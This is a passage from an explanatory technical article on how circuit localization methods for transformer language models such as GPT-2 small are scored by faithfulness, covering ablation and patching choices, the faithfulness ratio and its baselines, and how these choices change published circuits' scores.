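# Scoring circuit localization methods on real language models by faithfulness, without a known answer

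## Circuits, localization methods and the missing answer key

Circuit localization is the search for the parts of a neural network that produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what networks do by working out how their internal components interact. Most of the work concerns transformer language models. A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the part that carries out the behaviour. A *localization method* ranks or selects components or connections to form such a circuit. The many existing methods often pick out different circuits for the same behaviour, and nobody knows which circuit is right for a model trained on ordinary text.

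### The model as a graph

A transformer language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a raw score, the *logit*, for every token that might come next. It does this through a series of layers, each with several *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text, and an *MLP block*, which transforms the information at each position separately. Circuit researchers usually study GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 117 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads each.

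Every head and MLP block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which every later component takes as its input. Each component's input is therefore a sum with one term for each component upstream, so researchers can draw the model as a graph. The *nodes* are the heads and MLP blocks, and an *edge* from one node to a later one stands for a single term in the later node's sum. Researchers can therefore change what node A sends to node B without changing what A sends to C. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, and *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) counts 3.88 million in CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times larger.

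The standard example of a behaviour is indirect object identification. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a competent model continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this. Its main measure was the *logit difference*, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". This separates the choice between the two names from everything else the model has to get right, such as predicting that a name comes next. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts of this type, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

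Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads that work in roughly three stages. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use that signal to turn the attention of later heads away from "John". These later heads, which they called name movers, then copy the remaining name to the output. Proposing such a circuit means claiming that its heads choose the name and that the other heads contribute little to the choice. Testing that claim requires switching parts of the model off.

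### Ablation and activation patching

*Ablation* means replacing a component's activation (the vector it outputs) with another value to remove its contribution. The crudest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant, so they used the average activation over a set of similar prompts instead.

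Much of the later work takes the replacement from a *counterfactual input*, a paired prompt that differs from the original only in the respect under study. For the prompt above, a suitable counterfactual is "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave an apple to". No name repeats, so nothing rules out "John", and Hanna and colleagues report that such a change leaves the two names about equally probable. *Activation patching* means putting an activation from one run into another. Patching from the Sally prompt removes the information about which name came up twice and keeps the grammar, the store and the apple. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for localization methods, uses this kind of counterfactual to test circuits for the task. It cites the usual argument that a patched component takes only values it would take on some input, whereas a constant may push the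 model into a state that no text produces.

The choice of partner prompt also determines which components the circuit can include. A head that detects only that a person's name should come next behaves the same way on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing, and a search based on the Sally prompt will leave it out. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also points out that partner prompts are easy to write for sentences built from a template but much harder to write for natural text.

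Ablating a circuit and checking whether the behaviour disappears shows whether the model needs the circuit, while ablating everything else and checking whether the behaviour survives shows whether the circuit is enough. The two tests can give very different results. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been contributing little took over. Judged by that result alone, the name movers hardly matter, but the 26-head circuit that contains them kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when the researchers ablated every other head and left the MLP blocks intact. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an idealised model that has two separate circuits, either of which can do the task. The behaviour of that model survives both when one circuit is removed and when only that circuit is kept.

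For edges, Hanna and colleagues state the second kind of test, ablating everything outside the circuit, as a rule for computing each node's input:

input(v) = Σ [ i(u,v) · z(u) + (1 − i(u,v)) · z′(u) ]

The sum runs over all nodes u upstream of v. The switch i(u,v) is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. The term z(u) is the output of u in the current run, and z′(u) is its output on the counterfactual prompt. With every switch at 1, this is an ordinary run on the original prompt, and with every switch at 0, it is equivalent to a run on the counterfactual. Proposed circuits typically keep a few per cent of the edges or fewer, so nearly all the edges in such a test carry outputs from the Sally prompt. If the circuit is right, the model should still answer "Mary".

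### How the methods find circuits

Most methods first score every node or edge, then keep a subset (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The simplest selection rule keeps the edges with the highest scores. That can leave fragments with no path from the input to the output, so some researchers build the circuit backwards from the output, adding at each step the highest-scoring edge that connects to the circuit so far. The families of methods below differ mainly in how they score edges.

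*Exact activation patching* measures each edge's effect directly. It replaces the edge's activation with the counterfactual one, runs the model again and records how far the logit difference moves. This takes one forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) per edge and per prompt, or more than 32,000 passes for a single prompt in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues excluded any method that ran for more than a week, so they could not apply it to their larger models. The method is exact only for the effect of one swap with the rest of the model intact. Testing a circuit removes thousands of edges together, and a component that matters can look dispensable when patched alone, as the name movers and their backups show.

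*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates all of these effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, developed it from an idea of the researcher Neel Nanda. A gradient gives the rate at which the logit difference changes when a node's input moves slightly. Multiply that rate by the actual gap between the two activations, and the result approximates the effect of the swap:

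score(u→v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · ∇L(v)

Here L is the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed, and ∇L(v) is its gradient with respect to the input of v on the original prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass (which computes the gradients) are enough to score every edge in the model, but the scores are less accurate than those from exact patching. Syed and colleagues compared the two on a small model that completes Python documentation and found a weak relation (R² = 0.27).

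EAP can score an important edge near zero, because the gradient at the starting point can be flat even when a full swap would have a large effect. *EAP with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues, takes the gradient at several blends of the counterfactual and the original input and averages the results. Five blends proved sufficient, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP but still far less than exact patching. A variant blends the activations inside the model instead of the input, and its compute rises further with the number of layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes another approximation, relevance patching, which needs a single backward pass and replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total credit from one layer to the next.

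*Greedy pruning* starts from the whole model and removes edges one at a time. The best-known version is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC goes through the nodes from the output back to the input and tries removing each incoming edge. After each removal, it measures the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the predictions of the full model and those of the pruned one. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays out. Unlike exact patching and EAP, ACDC therefore takes earlier cuts into account in each decision. The result can also depend on the order of the cuts, as Conmy and colleagues found in one experiment. The number of steps is proportional to the number of edges, and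 Bhaskar and colleagues judge the method unworkable beyond a few hundred examples or for models with billions of parameters.

*Learned masks* turn circuit finding into a training problem. The model's own weights stay fixed, and each edge gets a mask value between 0 and 1 that mixes its original activation with its counterfactual one, a continuous version of the switch i(u,v). Gradient descent adjusts all the mask values together, with one penalty for departing from the full model's predictions and another for keeping too many edges. At the end, each value is set to 0 or 1. Edge Pruning, from Bhaskar and colleagues, works this way, as does uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which Mueller and colleagues included in their benchmark. The advantage is that training selects edges together, as a set. The main drawback is memory use, since every node needs its own mixture of inputs. Bhaskar and colleagues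 reached 13 billion parameters by spreading the training over several GPUs, while Mueller and colleagues could not fit UGS for their larger models on one 80-gigabyte GPU. A learned mask is also trained on nearly the same task used to score it, which is to keep the model's output steady while counterfactual activations fill the rest of the graph. That should help its score whether or not it has the right edges.

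*Information flow routes* do without intervention altogether. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, start from the fact that each node's input is a sum and rate each term by how close it lies to the total:

proximity(z, y) = max( ‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0 )

Here y is the total, z is one term, and the bars denote vector length, measured as the sum of absolute values. Each edge's share is the proximity of its term divided by the combined proximity of all the terms. The method needs only a single forward pass and no partner prompt. Ferrando and Voita report that it takes about 5 seconds on the indirect object task, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. Their routes include the heads that Wang and colleagues found, along with general-purpose heads that are active on almost any text.

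They also argue that patching is fragile. In a task where the model must complete a year range with a later year, researchers had used a start year ending in "01" as the counterfactual. Predicting a year after "01" still requires comparing numbers, and different heads stand out when "00" is used instead. This is a fair criticism of that choice of counterfactual, but their own approach is still weak because it is non-causal. A term can make up much of a sum even if the model's choice between "Mary" and "John" doesn't depend on it.

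More recent methods mostly combine these techniques. Arad and colleagues collected eight of them. Some average the scores of several gradient methods or use such scores to initialize a learned mask. One discards edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of the data.

### Nothing to check the answers against

Researchers could tell which of these methods works best by comparing their circuits with the true one, but no true circuit is known for GPT-2 small, let alone for larger models. Analysts have worked out a handful of circuits by hand, and early comparisons treated these as the answer key. Conmy and colleagues did so, but warned that the published circuits probably contain superfluous edges and lack some important ones.

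The indirect object circuit is among the most carefully studied of them, and it is a good hypothesis with gaps that Wang and colleagues reported themselves. They reasoned that if the circuit were complete, removing any group of its heads should do the same damage to the circuit running alone as to the full model. This held for randomly chosen groups, but a search for the worst case found groups where the logit differences of the circuit and the full model were as much as 3.09 apart, compared with a starting value of 3.56. They also left the MLP blocks unexplained, although the model fails the task without them.

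Results graded against such hypotheses are hard to interpret. Syed and colleagues found that EAP recovered the published circuits better than ACDC on two tasks out of three, even though EAP poorly approximates the patching that ACDC carries out. The gradient may capture something useful that the single swaps miss, or the published circuits may be a poor standard, and the comparison doesn't show which. Agreement between ACDC and the published circuits also partly reflects a shared technique, since analysts found those circuits largely by patching and ACDC automates their procedure. Finally, agreement with a published circuit doesn't guarantee that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG circuits both shared many nodes with the reference circuits, but the EAP-IG circuits preserved more of the model's behaviour.

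Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) conclude in *INTERPBENCH* that no procedure for checking circuits can be validated while the true circuits are unknown. They therefore train small transformers to compute their answers through a prescribed circuit. This makes it possible to count how many true edges a method finds and how many false ones it adds, but only on models that have no other use. The alternative is to study pretrained models without knowing their true circuits, and to score a circuit by its *faithfulness*, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Mueller and colleagues apply this score to models of up to 8 billion parameters.

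## How the faithfulness of one circuit is computed

Scoring a circuit takes three measurements of the same model: intact, with everything outside the circuit ablated, and fully ablated. The score is the circuit's result, rescaled so that the fully ablated model scores 0 and the intact model scores 1.

### Running only the circuit

For the indirect object task, the procedure has four steps.

1. Run the full model on the original prompt, in which John gives the apple, and record the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".
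2. Run the full model on the counterfactual prompt, in which Sally gives the apple. Store the output of every node, and record the same logit difference, "Mary" minus "John".
3. Run the model on the original prompt again, but send the outputs stored in step 2 along every edge outside the circuit.
4. Record the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" at the end of this patched run.

Researchers repeat this over many prompts and average the results. Steps 1 and 2 don't depend on the circuit, so scoring another circuit takes only one more run per prompt.

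The model recomputes every node during the patched run, so the result is not just a mixture of activations from two finished runs. Hanna and colleagues point out that a node inside the circuit may receive partly counterfactual input, which makes its output differ from its output in an ordinary run. For example, if a circuit keeps only one edge into a name mover, from an earlier head, the name mover receives that head's current output and stored counterfactual outputs along its other incoming edges. Any resulting error in the name mover's output passes to later nodes.

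If all of a node's incoming edges lie outside the circuit, the node reproduces its counterfactual output, so keeping its outgoing edges has no effect. Hanna and colleagues delete such nodes before scoring. On subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a verb like "are", this deletion emptied the EAP circuits with 100 and 200 edges. Other methods avoided the problem by giving a high score to the edge from the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input words) to the first MLP block. A circuit without that edge can contain many of the right heads and still fail, because the heads never receive the original words.

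Researchers can also do the reverse, running the model on the counterfactual prompt and inserting the circuit's activations from the original one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* why this is a looser test. A name mover's output on the original prompt already depends on everything upstream of it, inside or outside the circuit, so inserting that output can restore the answer "Mary" even if the circuit lacks the edges that produced it. When counterfactual activations instead fill every edge outside the circuit, information about the original prompt can reach the output only through the circuit.

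### The ratio

The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues turns the three measurements into one number:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the empty circuit. The empty circuit has no edges, so m(∅) is the value from the counterfactual run in step 2. The denominator is the total change the ablation can cause, and the numerator is the part of that change the circuit prevents. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) had used the same ratio with average activations in place of counterfactual ones.

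Take an invented example in which the full model has a logit difference of +4 and the fully ablated model has −2, so that it prefers "John". The denominator is 4 − (−2) = 6. Three circuits then score as follows:

- Circuit A, at +2.5: (2.5 + 2) / 6 = 0.75
- Circuit B, at +7: (7 + 2) / 6 = 1.5
- Circuit C, at −3: (−3 + 2) / 6 ≈ −0.17

The benchmark defines m with the opposite sign. Arad and colleagues restate its definition as the logit for the counterfactual prompt's answer minus the logit for the original prompt's answer, and Marks and colleagues list their outputs in the same order. The ratio is unchanged because reversing the sign of m reverses the signs of both the numerator and the denominator. For circuit A, the calculation becomes (−2.5 − 2) / (−4 − 2) = −4.5 / −6 = 0.75, as before.

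A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than keeping nothing, and a score of 1 means that its average logit difference equals the full model's. Circuit A scores 0.75, so its average logit difference is three quarters of the way from the value with nothing kept to the full model's value. Because the score measures only the output, it doesn't mean that the circuit contains three quarters of the relevant components.

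A circuit scores above 1, or overshoots, when it leaves out parts of the model that suppress the correct answer. Wang and colleagues found two such heads in GPT-2 small, which they named negative name movers. These heads attend to names as the name movers do but lower the logit of the name they attend to. The researchers speculate that this helps the model hedge, reducing its loss when it is wrong. Patching either head raises the logit difference considerably, so a circuit that keeps the name movers but leaves out the negative ones may favour "Mary" more strongly than the full model does.

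A negative score means that the circuit pushes the model further towards "John" than ablating everything would. This could happen if the circuit kept a negative head and dropped the heads that normally outweigh it. A circuit can prefer the wrong answer and still have a positive score. In the invented example, a circuit at −1 prefers "John" but scores 0.17, and a circuit that prefers neither name scores 0.33.

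The ratio has no fixed upper or lower limit, which Mueller and colleagues count as a weakness. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that keep at least 85% of the behaviour with 1–2% of the edges. On the indirect object task, their circuits from exact activation patching soon passed 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6 when the search used the logit difference. Marks and colleagues set a strict threshold so that their circuit would have few enough nodes to label by hand, and the circuit they interpreted scored only 0.21. Their account of how the model chooses a verb form may be correct for the part of the behaviour it covers, which is about a fifth by this measure.

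### Why the empty circuit is the baseline

A simpler score divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Wang and colleagues computed their figure of 87% this way, and Miller and colleagues call the measure "logit difference recovered". Its advantage is that its sign shows which name the circuit prefers, but its zero point does not depend on the ablation. In the invented example, the empty circuit would score −50% and circuit A would score 62.5%.

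The problem is worse if the ablation leaves much of the behaviour in place. Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is +4 on the original prompt and still +3 on the counterfactual prompt. A circuit with no edges would then recover 75% of the logit difference and look quite good. Subtracting m(∅) gives the circuit no credit for that +3. Marks and colleagues describe this baseline as the model's "prior" performance, meaning its performance when given information about the task but not about the particular input. Omitting this subtraction probably matters little for Wang and colleagues' circuit, because they averaged activations over prompts with three unrelated names, which should favour neither "Mary" nor "John".

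Faithfulness scores become unstable when the baseline m(∅) is close to m(N), because the denominator is then nearly zero and small changes in the circuit's output cause large changes in the score. If the denominator were 0.1 instead of 6, a shift of 0.1 in the logit difference would change faithfulness by 1. Researchers therefore need a behaviour that the model shows clearly and a counterfactual that removes it.

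### How the counterfactual defines the task

The counterfactual affects both the baseline's value and the meaning of the score. Instead of using the Sally prompt, a researcher could swap the name in the second clause of the original: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". The right answer is now "John". If GPT-2 small performs as well on the swapped prompt as on the original, m(∅) changes from about 0 to about −3.56, the negative of the full model's value. A circuit that gives the two names equal logits would score 0 with the Sally prompt as the counterfactual and 0.5 with the swapped one.

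Both scores are correct because the two tests measure different things. With the swapped names, every edge outside the circuit carries evidence for "John", which the circuit has to outweigh. With Sally, those edges carry no evidence for either name, so the circuit only has to supply some.

The tests also differ in which components a circuit can omit. If a head signals only that some name has appeared twice, without indicating which, its output is the same on the original and swapped prompts, so patching it has no effect and the circuit can omit it. On the Sally prompt no name repeats, so the head's output changes and a faithful circuit may need to include it. Swapping the names therefore tests how the model identifies which name is repeated, while inserting a new name also tests how it detects the repetition.

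A third option is to replace all the names. In the prompts that Miller and colleagues describe, Gary and Nora go to the store and Naomi buys the flowers. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its computations before the first changed word are identical in the two runs. On the Sally prompt, these include all the computations on the opening clause, so the information that Mary and John were there is the same in both runs. When all the names change, the circuit must both choose the name "Mary" and carry it from the opening clause to the output.

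Miller and colleagues give the example of a task in which the language model Pythia 2.8B names which of three sports a famous player plays. When all activations were replaced with averages, the ablated model picked the right sport about a third of the time, as random guessing would. It was right 0% of the time when the replacements came from a prompt about a player of a different sport, because those activations supply a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task. The choice of replacement values can also change a published circuit's score a great deal.

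### Other ways to compare a circuit with the model

The ratio is only one way of comparing the circuit's output with the model's. The table applies three alternatives to the invented example.

| Run | Logit difference | Faithfulness | Plain difference from full model | KL divergence, if only the two names were possible | Preferred name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | +4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Mary |
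| Everything ablated | −2 | 0 | 6 | 2.00 | John |
| Circuit A | +2.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.034 | Mary |
| Circuit B | +7 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.037 | Mary |
| Circuit C | −3 | −0.17 | 7 | 2.90 | John |

Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as the *plain difference*, ignoring its sign. Their 26-head circuit was 0.46 away from the full model's 3.56. This measure needs no baseline and has no denominator that could approach zero, but it stays in the units of the task. A gap of 0.46 is small when ablation can change the output by 6 and large when ablation can change it by only 1. Hanna and colleagues normalized their scores because they compared six tasks, some measured in logits and others in probabilities. The plain difference also hides the direction of the error. A circuit that scored +5.5 would be as far from the model as circuit A, although one overshoots and the other falls short.

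*KL divergence* compares the probabilities that the model and the circuit assign to every token in the vocabulary:

KL = Σ p(t) · ln( p(t) / q(t) )

The sum runs over all tokens t, where p(t) is the full model's probability for t and q(t) is the circuit's. The result is 0 if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence because it applies to any task, including those with no obvious pair of answers to compare. It also covers more of the output than the logit difference does. GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 49%, so about half of the probability goes to other tokens, and the logit difference ignores nearly all of that half. A circuit could put "the" far above both names and still score 1 on faithfulness measured by logit difference, provided that "Mary" kept the same lead over "John", but its KL divergence would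 be large.

Because KL divergence covers the whole output distribution, it also penalizes a circuit for changes unrelated to the choice of name, which is a drawback for anyone who cares only about that choice. It also treats overshoot differently. Circuit B is twice as far from the full model as circuit A in logits, but their KL divergences are almost equal. At +4 the model already gives "Mary" 98% of the probability shared by the two names, so going to +7 changes the probabilities very little. Which circuit is closer to the model therefore depends on whether we measure in logits or probabilities.

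KL divergence is never negative, so errors on different prompts can't cancel when researchers average them, as they would for the circuit in the example with logit differences of +1 and +7. This makes KL divergence convenient for finding individual failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses it to look for the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from the full model.

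*Answer agreement* is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the model. Accuracy is the share on which the circuit gives the correct answer, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports it alongside KL divergence. Both measures are easy to understand, but they ignore how strongly the circuit prefers its answer. Circuits A and B score equally well, and so would a circuit with a logit difference of +0.1, which makes "Mary" only about 1.1 times as probable as "John".

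A circuit's agreement with the model and its accuracy are nearly equal on the indirect object task, where GPT-2 small prefers the correct name on 99.3% of prompts. The two measures can differ more on harder tasks. If a model answers 75% of prompts correctly, a circuit that reproduces all of its answers is also 75% accurate, while one that always answers correctly disagrees with the model on a quarter of the prompts. Researchers have to decide whether they want a circuit that reproduces the model's mistakes or one that answers correctly.

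### Parts that help and parts that matter

According to Mueller and colleagues, earlier work used the word "circuit" both for the parts that make the model perform the task well and for the smallest set of parts that replicates its behaviour, including its failures. The negative name movers belong only in the second kind of circuit. In the invented example, circuit B is the best of the three for someone who wants parts that help, because it favours "Mary" most strongly. Circuit A is better than B for someone who wants to replicate the model, because it misses the target value of 1 by 0.25, while B misses it by 0.5.

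The aim also affects how a method should select edges. Hanna and colleagues ranked edges by the absolute value of their estimated effect, so harmful edges could enter the circuit. They note that choosing the edges with the highest positive scores would give circuits that perform better but would leave out components that matter because they reduce performance. Mueller and colleagues therefore summarize a method's results with two metrics, CPR, which rewards high faithfulness, and CMD, which rewards faithfulness close to 1.

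However, a circuit can score exactly 1 without containing every part that matters. Suppose, for simplicity, that the contributions of the invented model's parts add up. Starting from −2, the helpful parts contribute +8 and the harmful parts −2, which gives the full model's +4. A circuit that omits a quarter of the helpful contribution and all of the harmful parts also reaches +4, because −2 + 6 = 4, so it scores 1.

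Wang and colleagues found a real case of this when they compared their 26-head circuit with a naive version that left out the negative name movers and the backup heads, which take over when the name movers fail. The naive circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. The naive circuit looked worse only when they removed more heads from both the circuit and the model, because the model then often kept working and the naive circuit did not. Hanna and colleagues suspected a similar problem on a task where the model names an object's category, such as "gems" for diamonds. A version of EAP-IG reached full faithfulness there with 2,000 edges, and neither set of circuits based on exact patching did. The researchers warn that EAP-IG may have done so by missing important heads with negative effects.

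### What a high score supports

A score near 1 is evidence that the edges in the circuit are sufficient to restore the average logit difference on the prompts tested when the edges outside it carry counterfactual values. This evidence is causal, unlike a finding that some heads are active during the task.

The rest of the model still runs when a circuit is tested, so a circuit with a faithfulness score of 1 can depend on it for anything the original and counterfactual prompts have in common, such as the grammar of the sentence. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* therefore overstates what the test shows when it describes faithfulness as a circuit's ability to perform the task in isolation.

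The circuit's size also matters, because the full model scores 1 by definition. Marks and colleagues used the score to compare circuits made of individual neurons with circuits made mainly of *features*, which are directions in the model's activations that a separate network learns to pick out. On subject-verb agreement, a feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

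A high score also doesn't show that the model needs the circuit. To test whether it does, Marks and colleagues applied the same formula to the circuit's complement, which is everything in the model except the circuit. The ideal score for the complement is 0. *RelP* (2025) and *Sparse Transformer* (2026) also report both scores.

The calculation uses only a list of edges, with no information about what each head does, so a high score cannot confirm a label such as "name mover". Wang and colleagues supported that label with a separate experiment, calculating what each head would output if it attended entirely to one name. For the name movers, that name was among the five most favoured tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

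## How ablation, averaging and data change the score

Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect object circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit on the same model with small changes to the procedure, and one change brought the figure close to 150%. Their study extended earlier comparisons of some ablation types and metrics to a larger set of choices.

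### Six choices behind a test

Miller and colleagues describe a test by six choices. The table lists these choices for the test that produced the 87% figure and for the edge test of Hanna and colleagues.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues | Hanna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, features | Heads | Heads and MLP blocks |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes | Edges |
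| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or the value from another prompt | Average | Value from the counterfactual prompt |
| Token positions | Each position separately, or all alike | Separately | All alike |
| Direction | Remove the original prompt's activations, or restore them in a counterfactual run | Remove | Remove |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside | Everything outside |

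Testing whole paths is the most specific test, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it often requires too much computation. Token positions matter because a head runs at every position in the prompt. Wang and colleagues included the name mover heads only at the last position, where the model has to produce a name, and ablated them at every other position.

Miller and colleagues compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two agreed on all six choices.

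### Published circuits under other procedures

Wang and colleagues proposed particular connections between the heads in their circuit, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. This left every connection between two heads in the circuit intact, including some that the circuit leaves out, such as the edges to the name movers from heads that attend to the previous token. Miller and colleagues ablated these extra edges too, and the average score came close to 150%. On balance, the extra edges must therefore have been reducing the model's preference for the correct name. Ablating edges tests the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed, and by this test the circuit's behavior is much further from the full model's than their own score suggested.

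The score fell when Miller and colleagues ablated at every token position and when they took replacement values from single prompts instead of averages, although the second effect was statistically clear only for nodes. The score rose steadily with the number of prompts behind each average, and about four prompts were enough to reproduce the 87%. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average over so few prompts still reflects particular names and pushes the model towards particular wrong answers. If so, the published figure is partly a product of a small reference set. Prompts that open with "John and Mary" before John gives the apple scored consistently higher than prompts that open with "Mary and John".

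Miller and colleagues found similar swings in a circuit from a four-layer model without MLP blocks, which completes Python documentation with the name of the next argument. When the circuit's discoverers replaced the outputs of all other heads with those from another prompt, the circuit gave the right argument name 58% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model. The circuit's description also says at which token positions each connection matters, but the discoverers did not use this information in their test. When Miller and colleagues also ablated the heads at the positions that the description omits, the score dropped sharply, so the heads probably do useful work there. When they ablated edges, using averages gave much higher scores than using activations from another prompt. Depending on which of these tests they had used, the discoverers might have trusted their circuit more or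 had good reason to doubt it.

The score changed most for the sports-task circuit in Pythia 2.8B. The circuit could name the right sport when its discoverers replaced activations in the rest of the model with averages. When the replacements came from a prompt about a player of a different sport, its accuracy fell to zero, no better than with everything ablated. The discoverers wanted to find where the model recalls the fact rather than a complete circuit, so this result doesn't refute them. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed the behaviour with both kinds of replacement, which supports their claim.

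### When the ablation decides what belongs in the circuit

Miller and colleagues argue that no single right answer underlies these differing results, so the differences are not just measurement error. Their evidence comes from a tiny transformer in which every component's function is known, because a program called Tracr compiled it from explicit instructions. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". The only information the model uses from one of its edges is the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing that edge's activation with one from another input therefore doesn't change the model's output, and the edge can be left out of the circuit. But replacing the activation with zero destroys the position information, so the circuit has to include the edge.

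Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods on this model, scoring them against the circuit that is correct under zero ablation. The methods themselves ablated with activations from other inputs, and they did fairly poorly. Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit that is correct for that kind of ablation, and adapted two of the methods to work on edges. All three methods then recovered the correct circuit perfectly, on this model and on a second one that reverses a sequence.

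Miller and colleagues advise matching the test to the circuit's description, by ablating edges if the circuit is a list of edges and treating positions separately if the description names them. They also advise choosing the replacement value according to what the researcher wants to explain. An average over indirect object prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the name, whereas zeros remove that information and the circuit must supply it too. In an online discussion of their work, they accepted a reader's correction that an average over ordinary web text would work as well as zeros for testing whether the circuit does both. A description of mean ablation therefore needs to specify which prompts were averaged.

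### A learned replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, disagree that the choice has to depend on the purpose. They start from one question: how well could the model have done on the task without this component? To answer it, they look for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces the component's output:

a* = argmin E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

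Here M(X) is the full model's prediction on prompt X, and M(X, a) is its prediction when the component outputs a on every prompt. L measures how far apart the two predictions are, E averages over the prompts of the task, and argmin picks the value of a that minimizes this average. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's average output and improve it by gradient descent.

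They justify this value by distinguishing two kinds of damage. *Deletion* is the loss of information that the component carried about the prompt, and only this damage measures how much the component mattered. *Spoofing* is the harm from false information that the replacement inserts. Suppose a head signals that "John" has appeared twice, and a researcher replaces its output with one from a prompt in which "Tom" appears twice. Later heads lose the signal about John and receive one about Tom, who isn't in the sentence, so they may behave in ways that training never shaped.

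Any replacement that ignores the current prompt deletes all the information the component carried about that prompt. Such replacements can therefore differ only in how much they spoof, so the least harmful one gives the best estimate of the effect of deletion. Li and Janson prove that no such replacement does less damage than the best constant, a*. This holds even for random replacements, because the damage from a random replacement is the average of the damage from the constants it could be, and none of those does less damage than a*.

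The table compares six replacements for each head and MLP block of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Its last column shows, for the median component, the damage from the learned constant as a share of the damage from each replacement.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with paired counterfactual | Damage from learned constant as a share of this |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Average over task prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
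| Value from a random task prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Average over counterfactual prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Learned constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Value from the paired counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

By Li and Janson's reasoning, spoofing accounts for about two thirds of the damage from an ordinary average and nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeros. The learned constant's ranking of the components is also the closest to the paired counterfactual's. Li and Janson regard the paired counterfactual as the best of the older options, because the partner prompt shares most of its words with the original and so rarely leads to values that contradict the rest of the model. However, someone has to design a partner prompt for every task, and the shared words may leak information that a true removal would delete.

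The proof shows which constant does the least damage, but it is less clear whether doing the least damage is the right standard for scoring a circuit. Gradient descent fits the constants to the full model's predictions, so they can supply anything useful that stays the same from prompt to prompt, such as a general push towards names. A circuit could then score well without the parts that normally provide that push. Ordinary averages also supply some of it, but they aren't tuned to do so. Li and Janson found smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablations gave, as would be expected from a more helpful replacement value. The choice between a learned constant and a paired counterfactual therefore still depends on how much the rest of the model should help the circuit.

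### Averaging over prompts

Researchers can agree on the ablation and still get different scores from the same runs, depending on when they divide. For each prompt, let Q(N) be the change in the full model's logit difference between the counterfactual and the original prompt, and let Q(C) be the part of that change that the circuit reproduces. There are two ways to combine the prompts:

ratio of averages = Σ Q(C) / Σ Q(N)

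average of ratios = (1/n) · Σ [ Q(C) / Q(N) ]

The sums run over the n prompts. In the following invented example, the circuit's value differs from the full model's by one logit on every prompt.

| Prompt | Q(N), full model | Q(C), circuit | Q(C) / Q(N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |

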